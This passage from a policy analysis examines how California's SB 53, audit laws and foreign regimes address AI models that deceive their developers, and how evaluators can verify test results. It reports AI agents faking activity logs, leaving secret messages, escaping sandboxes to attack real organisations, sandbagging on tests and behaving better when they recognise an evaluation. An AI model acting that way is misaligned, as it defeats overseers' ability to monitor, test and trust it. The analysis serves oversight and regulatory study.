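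The internal-use summaries could show more, because companies often use a model themselves before anyone else can. But the duty covers only assessments a company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to assess less. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that has promised to assess internal use cannot lawfully stop.

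The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3% for refusing access. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must still report an incident within 15 days, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't. The Attorney General might still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, but the penalty under that law is at most $2,500 per violation.

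### What employees can report

An employee may be the only person who knows that a model has deceived its developer and wants the state to know. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Employees can sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

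The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors late in the process, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised how far such amendments had narrowed the protection. A product engineer who sees an agent deleting its logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Outside evaluators are not covered because they are not the developer's employees.

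The content of the employee's report also matters. An employee who reports that the company skipped sandbagging tests promised in its framework is describing a violation, but one who reports only that the model lies to the company may be describing neither a violation nor a catastrophic danger.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Because large developers have to follow their own frameworks, a voluntary promise about deception becomes a legal duty. The first public dispute over this duty came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, but the Midas Project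 said OpenAI appeared not to have put the safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report. That defence shows a weakness in the law, because a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely. It can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Still, the Midas Project could make its complaint only because the framework and the safety report were public. No ruling or penalty in the case was publicly known by early December.

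### The deception clause, element by element

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

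The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques". A false progress report or an altered log would surely count, but it's less clear whether staying silent would. The word "to" before "subvert" suggests that the deception must serve that purpose. The best evidence of a model's purpose would be its raw reasoning or activations. Only the developer has these, so in practice the developer decides whether this requirement is met, and the state cannot check.

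The deception must be "against the frontier developer". This excludes deception of customers and the public, and seems to exclude deception of independent testers. The clause would cover a model that deceived evaluators at CAISI only if the model also deceived the developer, for instance because the developer relied on CAISI's results.

Controls presumably include permissions, test environments cut off from the internet and the ability to shut a model down. Monitoring would include activity logs and any system that reads the model's reasoning. A model that falsely tells its developer that all 40 software tests passed has deceived the developer, but hasn't obviously subverted controls or monitoring. Tests of dangerous abilities are a borderline case, because a company that uses the scores to decide which safeguards a model needs could reasonably regard the tests as monitoring.

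The exemption for evaluations has a sensible purpose, since developers would have a reason to run fewer deception tests if every test that found deception produced an incident report. But most of the good evidence about deception comes from these tests, so the exemption keeps the findings a government would most like to see out of incident reports. Those findings might appear in a transparency report, but only in summary and only if the company releases the model.

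The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is probably the hardest to meet. The incident has to show a greater risk of harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though no one needs to have been hurt. The law gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer that already considered its model dangerous could argue that a new deception only confirmed what it knew.

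### Four test cases

Suppose a shop's chatbot, built on a frontier model, invents a refund policy. This isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the model deceived a customer rather than its developer. This holds even if the false claim is serious and the model internally represented it as false. Consumer protection law may apply, but the state won't learn of the lie through SB 53.

**A model sandbags in a planned test.** Whether the developer must report this depends on what it designed the test to elicit. If it built the test to see whether the model would hide its abilities, the exemption applies and it need not report the result. If it was running an ordinary hacking test and discovered by accident that the model had failed on purpose, the exemption probably does not apply, since the test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception. Reporting would then depend on whether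 the test was part of the developer's monitoring and whether the hidden ability was dangerous enough. Concealing an ability to break into power stations might well be reportable, but concealing skill at school mathematics would not be.

**An agent hides its actions during internal use.** The clause fits this case best. Suppose an agent writing code for its developer gives itself access to the model weights, then deletes the log entry. It has used a deceptive technique against the developer, outside any evaluation, to defeat monitoring. Access to the weights could let it escape the developer's control, so there is a good argument that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the company discovered this on 1 March 2027, it would have to report it by 16 March. The report would only have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use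 was involved, so the company could leave out the log and the agent's reasoning. If the agent had deleted the log only to hide a failed software test, the incident probably wouldn't meet the risk requirement.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. SB 53 may have produced no document about this. The company has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. No incident report was due either if the deception appeared only in tests designed to elicit it.

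OpenAI would have had to mention the model in a confidential summary if it had assessed catastrophic risk from the model's internal use. It would have had to file an incident report if the model had deceived staff during ordinary work and the other elements of a reportable incident were met. Nothing public shows whether either happened. The state can therefore be unaware of a finding serious enough to stop a release, although Bonta could ask about it if he had grounds to investigate.

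### Why officials said the 2026 breaches fell outside the law

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had not met the reporting threshold. He did not go through the elements of that threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

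Much of the discussion overlooked the deception clause, which makes it harder to say whether the law covered the breach. The legislature's background paper for the hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody had reported harm of that kind, so by this description the law plainly did not cover the breach.

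KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and their reading is better because the exemption covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior." OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

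They were less sure about deception when they wrote in July, since nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear example of a deceptive technique against monitoring, provided the developer relied on that log.

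The remaining element is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to satisfy because the damage was limited and far from mass injury or billion-dollar losses. But the definition includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and about 700 agents joined this attack. The legal test is what the incident demonstrated about risk, not how much damage it did. The state's conclusion was defensible on 10 August, but the later findings weakened it. The Office of Emergency Services should have explained publicly how it applied the clause.

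Anthropic's incidents more clearly fall outside the clause. Guru told legislators that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open, and that Claude had not broken out of a closed environment. By this account, Claude attacked real organisations but did not deceive Anthropic to defeat its controls.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

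### Reports and enforcement so far

The number of incident reports California has received is not publicly known. The state runs a secure portal for them, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as open to developers and the public. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked in August whether any reports had arrived, Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

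Some of this uncertainty comes from the law's design. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, in aggregate and without names. If only two or three companies have reported incidents, the account may have to be very vague to keep them anonymous.

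Bonta has opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Shopifreaks, he said he was watching the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that attorneys general from other states have also demanded information and argue that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. These older laws may be more useful than SB 53 for finding out what happened, because investigators can demand records, while a California incident report contains only a short statement.

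No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

### Making the disclosures useful

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi (2026) wrote with a group led by Scott Singer, was published in November 2026 and advises California on carrying out SB 53. According to the report, companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which the government then verifies. This approach is meant to produce evidence for later policy without locking in premature rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law for relying on disclosure rather than approval before release, because this leaves room to experiment.

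The statute provides much weaker verification than this account suggests. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report itself says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

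It also identifies choices that the state has to make early, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incoming reports. For deception, the most useful early step would be for the Office of Emergency Services to publish worked examples of what it considers reportable, so that companies know whether a faked log counts. The office could also add optional questions to its portal, such as which version of the model was involved and whether the company has kept the model's reasoning. Repairing the clause would require the legislature to change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers.

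Meanwhile, officials can compare the documents they already have. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a fine-tuning test for sandbagging before each major release, then mentions only benchmark scores in its next transparency report. The mismatch suggests that the company may have broken its own framework, not that the model lies, and it gives the Attorney General a specific reason to demand the test records.

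### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to publish opinions about whether its products might cause a catastrophe, a subject on which experts disagree. The federal executive order of December 2025 encouraged such objections to state AI laws.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California support the argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that California probably violated the Constitution by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it found that a requirement to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material was probably unconstitutional too. Companies had to give those assessments only to the state, on request,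 so California cannot defend SB 53's confidential summaries just by saying that the public never sees them.

California's best reply begins with *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to make sellers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not too burdensome. The same appeals court relied on that rule in 2019 when it let Berkeley require shops to tell customers about mobile phone radiation. The state can also distinguish the two 2024 cases, because the laws in those cases pressed companies to take positions on other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and lets each company describe its own approach.

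The reply is strongest for incident reports. Whether an agent altered a log is a fact about a product, much like a drug company's report of a side effect. A framework or risk assessment involves more judgement, so a challenge to the duty to publish one would be more likely to succeed. Whether a model's behaviour was "deceptive" falls between fact and judgement, although the company can state the facts and give its own interpretation. The ban on misleading statements should be fairly safe when it applies to advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

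If a court strikes down one part of SB 53, the law provides that the rest survives. California could therefore lose the published frameworks but keep incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Losing the frameworks would also mean losing their promises about deception testing, which the Attorney General can now enforce.

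## Mandatory audits and inspections under other laws

SB 53 relies on what developers report about themselves. Other laws provide for a private auditor or a government official to check them. How useful such a check is for finding deception depends mostly on whether the auditor or official may test the model or only read the company's documents.

| Law or proposal | Who checks | What they may see | Who receives the result | Behaviour or paperwork |
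|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | A private auditor, if the developer hires one | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The client; the state learns only the auditor's methods | Either, depending on the contract |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Licensed private auditors, possibly assigned by the state | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Both |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The office | Paperwork |
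| China's 2023 generative AI measures | The internet regulator and other agencies | Explanations of data and algorithms; "necessary" technical support | The inspecting agency | Both, mainly to control content |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Officials of the science ministry | Documents and other materials, including at the company's premises | The ministry | Mainly paperwork |

### California's two acts on auditors

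Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 had passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Neither act requires a developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO before developing or operating a model. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

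The duties fall on the agency and the auditors. By 1 January 2028 the agency must set out how auditors apply for designation, what criteria they must meet, and how they can lose it. The statute requires only these criteria and procedures by then, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives the date as the deadline for certifying the organisations. An applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency could therefore ask whether an applicant knows how to test for sandbagging, though the act doesn't require it to.

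Under SB 813, a designated IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The bill does not require the IVO to tell the state what it found in any model, even if it caught a model deceiving its developer.

The act also defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of the bill had defined it as a check on whether the AI system or model itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The change matters for deception testing. If a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to fine-tune every major model to look for sandbagging, an auditor under the final definition would check that the company has a procedure for this test and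 followed it. The company could pass even if the model had fooled the test. An auditor examining the model itself would instead fine-tune a copy and look at the scores.

An IVO may do more than a covered audit, so a developer could hire one for a full set of deception tests, but SB 813 gives developers little legal reason to do so. Early versions of the bill would have helped developers of certified models defend lawsuits, first with a defence to liability and later with a presumption of reasonable care. In the final act, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That is probably the right rule for deception, because a model can earn a certificate by misleading the auditor. But it leaves the scheme dependent on reputation, customers and insurers to create demand.

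AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to a California Assembly analysis, the 2025 version of the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". It required auditors to meet minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct, and protected whistleblowers in certain cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes those standards as applying to audits under state statutes. The register would therefore matter much more if another law made audits compulsory. CIO Dive reports that the version Newsom signed sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

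### The executive order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two acts, Newsom moved towards compulsory checks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order asked two agencies to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The changes were to cover external safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a wider duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) makes clear that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

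One idea under consideration was to place independent third parties inside frontier companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They would verify each company's safety framework and independently assess its evaluations. This could be more useful for detecting deception than a scheduled audit, because someone inside the company might see an agent's false progress report soon after the agent made it. The third parties would still need permission to read the logs.

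The agencies' report, published on 18 November, makes recommendations that developers don't have to follow unless the legislature or a regulator with suitable powers turns them into rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

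The experiment on o3 checkpoints was possible only with OpenAI's help. If California compelled access during training, outside testers could run such experiments on any covered model. However, the state's summary does not specify what access testers would get. "Independent safety testing" could mean fine-tuning a reduced-safeguard version or only asking questions through an API. If a bill used the phrase without listing the permitted operations, each developer and its auditor would have to argue over what it allows.

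Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes further recommendations:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill.
- It would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.
- Developers would have 48 hours, down from 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.
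- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

The wider whistleblower protection would cover some of the people SB 53 leaves out, such as a contractor who notices that an agent has altered its logs. As the deception research shows, a model that recognises the shutdown demonstration as a test may comply then and resist later, so a successful demonstration is mostly evidence that the switch works when the model doesn't interfere.

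The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It gives officials no means of finding out whether the model is deceptive, so they would still need evidence before using it, probably from the auditors. A statute could make refusing to give testers access a ground for a shutdown order, but the published summaries include no such proposal.

The political prospects for legislation look fairly good. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on it, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation,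 and that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

A lawsuit might let the state examine a model more closely before any of this becomes law. In the same week as the report, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. His office can now use California's discovery rules to seek an examination of the models involved.

### New York and Illinois

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

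The RAISE Act does not require audits. An early draft would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. The version they passed required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Later amendments replaced most of that text with duties modelled on SB 53. This was a loss for deception testing, because readers can learn little from a sandbagging result unless they know how the developer prompted or fine-tuned the model.

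New York goes further than California in two respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, while California currently allows 15 days. The act also creates a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which can issue regulations and must publish annual reports. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

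The department's staff already examine banks and insurers on site, but the RAISE Act does not give them a comparable right to examine a model. The office could perhaps issue regulations requiring frameworks to describe how a developer tests for deception, and then compare the answers of several companies. Like California, it would be relying on developers' descriptions of the tests.

If a state requires an audit of whether a developer follows its own published framework, as under the Illinois law, the audit can be only as demanding as that framework. A company that never promised to look for sandbagging would pass without looking for it. To learn anything about the model's honesty from such an audit, the state would also have to set minimum contents for the framework or let the auditor run tests that the company did not choose.

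### Inspections in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, give officials a broad inspection power. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other national bodies. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and, on request, to explain the source, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Providers must also supply "necessary" technical and data support.

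Labelling rules, the instructions given to people who rate or annotate training examples, could help explain a model's deceptive behaviour. For example, if the rules required raters to prefer confident reports of success, an investigator would have reason to check whether the model had learned to report success falsely.

It is less clear whether technical support includes the weights. The wording is broad enough for an inspector to ask for activations or a fine-tuned copy if the inspection needs them. The inspecting agency receives the information and must keep trade secrets confidential. If other laws set no penalty, Article 21 lets officials issue a warning and order a correction, and suspend the service if the provider refuses.

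The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research that has not reached the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms, and in practice officials test their models before approving a launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and reviewing the models' training data.

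These reviews examine behaviour, but mainly to control content. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the required tests in a technical document published in February 2024, since succeeded by a national standard. Developers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The risks covered include political content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. Developers also draw a separate sample of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

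None of this measures honesty. A model that sincerely repeats a false history could pass, and a model that internally represents the correct account but deceptively denies any knowledge of the subject might pass too. A plain refusal to answer isn't necessarily deceptive, because it need not give the user a false belief. The document lists inaccurate answers among the risks for certain services, but accuracy is separate from honesty.

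There is no public record of Chinese officials using Article 19 to find out whether a model deceives its developer, users or evaluators. They may have the legal power to do so, at least for a public service, and their experience of testing many models would help. They would need different questions, along with access to the model's reasoning or activations.

### South Korea's investigation power

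South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT demand materials from an AI company, or send officials to investigate, if the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint about one. The officials may enter the company's premises and examine its books, documents and other materials. If they find a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

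Two of the duties behind this power could involve deception. Article 31 requires companies to label AI-generated content, including realistic fakes, so that people are not misled about its origin, but it does not cover a model that lies about its own actions. Article 32 comes closer to covering this. It requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for incidents, and report to the ministry on how they have done so. If a company had strong signs that its model was sandbagging and left them out of its risk assessment, the ministry could suspect a breach and investigate.

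Investigators could then look for the test results, and perhaps for logs, among the "other materials". Article 40 does not clearly entitle them to query the model or fine-tune it. The power resembles an EU request for information with a site visit added. It requires a suspected breach or a complaint, so it is poorly suited to routine testing.

The penalties are also small. The act as passed sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. That fine does not cover refusing to admit investigators. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, during which it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. No investigation into a model's honesty was publicly known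 by early December 2026.

### The argument over private auditors

The main argument for relying on private auditors, as California's recommendations would, is that they already have the skills. METR and Apollo Research have tested several developers' models, whereas the EU's evaluation unit is small and New York's office has yet to begin its work. An auditor that has built a good test for sandbagging can reuse it on the next developer's models. Private auditors can also pay salaries that a ministry often can't, and a government could draw on several firms at once after a major incident.

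Auditors depend on developers for money and access. SB 813 partly addresses the financial dependence. It lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying only for a favourable report, though an auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract.

California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports.

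METR relied on OpenAI's support to investigate the company's breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in API credits free of charge, according to The Next Web. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that the findings were wrong, and the finding that logs had been faked reflected badly on OpenAI. But if models in a family share a tendency to excuse or overlook a certain kind of concealment, one may miss it when used to investigate another. It would be sensible to have people and a model from another developer read a sample of the same records.

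Evidence from outside AI supports the November report's suggestion that officials assign the auditors. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar reform among industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the old system, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants later polluted less.

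The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeat measurements are also harder for AI. Anyone with the right equipment can sample a chimney again, but a second auditor can repeat a fine-tuning test only if the developer provides the same model version and access. A law that copied the Gujarat reform would need to require developers to preserve the tested version for some months.

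The November report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Auditors could use public computing power to train probes or run AI judges without asking a developer for credits. They would still need the developer to give them access to a closed model, because it runs only where the developer puts it. As long as audits are voluntary, a surcharge would also make them slightly less attractive to buy.

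Making audits compulsory does not guarantee that they happen. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law gave employers considerable discretion to decide whether their tools were covered, so the study could not determine how many of the others were breaking it. SB 53 uses a computing threshold, which gives developers less discretion over whether they are covered. But a vague duty to allow "appropriate" testing would give them discretion over what testing to allow, which matters most for detecting deception.

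Private auditors seem the better choice for carrying out the tests because few public bodies can currently do so. The case is much weaker for letting developers choose the auditors, set their access and receive the only copy of their findings. The state could instead assign models to licensed auditors, who would work with a list of operations fixed by law and send their findings to both the developer and a public office. California's recommendations would provide the licence and perhaps the assignment, but the legislature would have to add the list of operations and the duty to report.

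## Checking whether the access granted supports a finding

A developer may dispute a government's test result. Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model on one correct solution, its score on a set of hacking challenges rises by 40 percentage points, and they conclude that it had been sandbagging. The developer could reply that the evaluators tested the wrong version, that the model was reacting to the test, or that something other than sandbagging caused the increase. Evaluators should first check which model they tested, because a mistake there undermines every later step.

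### Identity: whether the tested model is the deployed one

Two products can share the same weights and behave differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that the previous pair differed by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated tasks. In July, users thought an earlier Fable had become less capable, when a filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model. An evaluator who didn't know about the filter might have accused Fable of sandbagging on tasks the older model had handled.

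Some changes are harder to notice. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter users' queries and steer Fable 5 without telling the users, to stop the model from helping develop rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours. A finding should therefore name the whole configuration: the weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the tools and the filters.

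The most direct way to check the weights is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any number in the file changes. Evaluators compute one hash for the weights they are testing and another for the weights used to serve customers. Matching hashes show that the files are identical, but evaluators also need to see which file the servers handling customer requests load. Hashing the weights does not check the system prompt or the filters.

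Without access to the servers, evaluators can compare outputs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method:

1. Send a prompt to the API and record its single answer.
2. Generate many answers to the same prompt from a trusted reference copy of the model.
3. Score all the answers and note where the API's answer ranks.
4. Repeat with many prompts and check whether the ranks are evenly spread.

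If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the reference answers, so with 99 of them it should land in the top ten about 10% of the time. If it does so 25% of the time over several hundred prompts, something differs. *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating reference answers for each prompt by calculating how likely the claimed model was to produce the API's answer.

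Both methods need a reference model, and for a closed model only the developer has one. A dishonest developer could supply the wrong model as both the reference and the model being tested, so evaluators should check the reference copy's hash. A mismatch between the two doesn't prove a substitution, because *API-TAIL* notes that different serving software can change a model's outputs even when the weights and settings stay the same. It also notes that a provider can fake the output patterns that some tests use as fingerprints. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a provider could mix answers from two models at random, or recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently.

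The rank test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that a provider cannot identify them. But ordinary prompts could easily have failed to trigger Fable's filter, which acted on the hardest tasks. Evaluators should run the comparison on both everyday prompts and prompts that resemble their test questions.

The identity check fails if the test version and the public product give clearly different answers to the same prompts and the developer cannot explain why. The remedy is to obtain a full record of both configurations and repeat the most important trials on the deployed one. A reduced-safeguard version differs on purpose, so a jump in its score is evidence about what the underlying model can do. Evaluators would still have to show that the version customers use underperforms.

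### Recognition: whether the model behaves differently in a test

Models are now good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found a maximum of 0.83 on different transcripts. Any government can run this check because it needs only an API, but the choice of transcripts affects the results. In *EvalDetectBench*, the identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in scores and could change which models ranked highest.

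Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. How often models do so unprompted varies so much between tests that evaluators can't rely on a rate from someone else's. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their reasoning texts in every condition. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

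Written mentions also undercount evaluation awareness. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. The tool found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns during safety audits, most of them with no written mention, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In the company's own coding work, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, so the model evidently distinguished the audits from ordinary work.

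In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of audits in which internal signs of evaluation awareness were linked to a choice the model made: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An evaluator needs that estimate to decide how far to trust a result.

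The easiest way to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested is to run the same task with and without telling it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

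Researchers with white-box access can also suppress the model's awareness and see what changes. The evidence from this is mixed:

- In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that adjusting its activations made it behave in a test as it did with real users.
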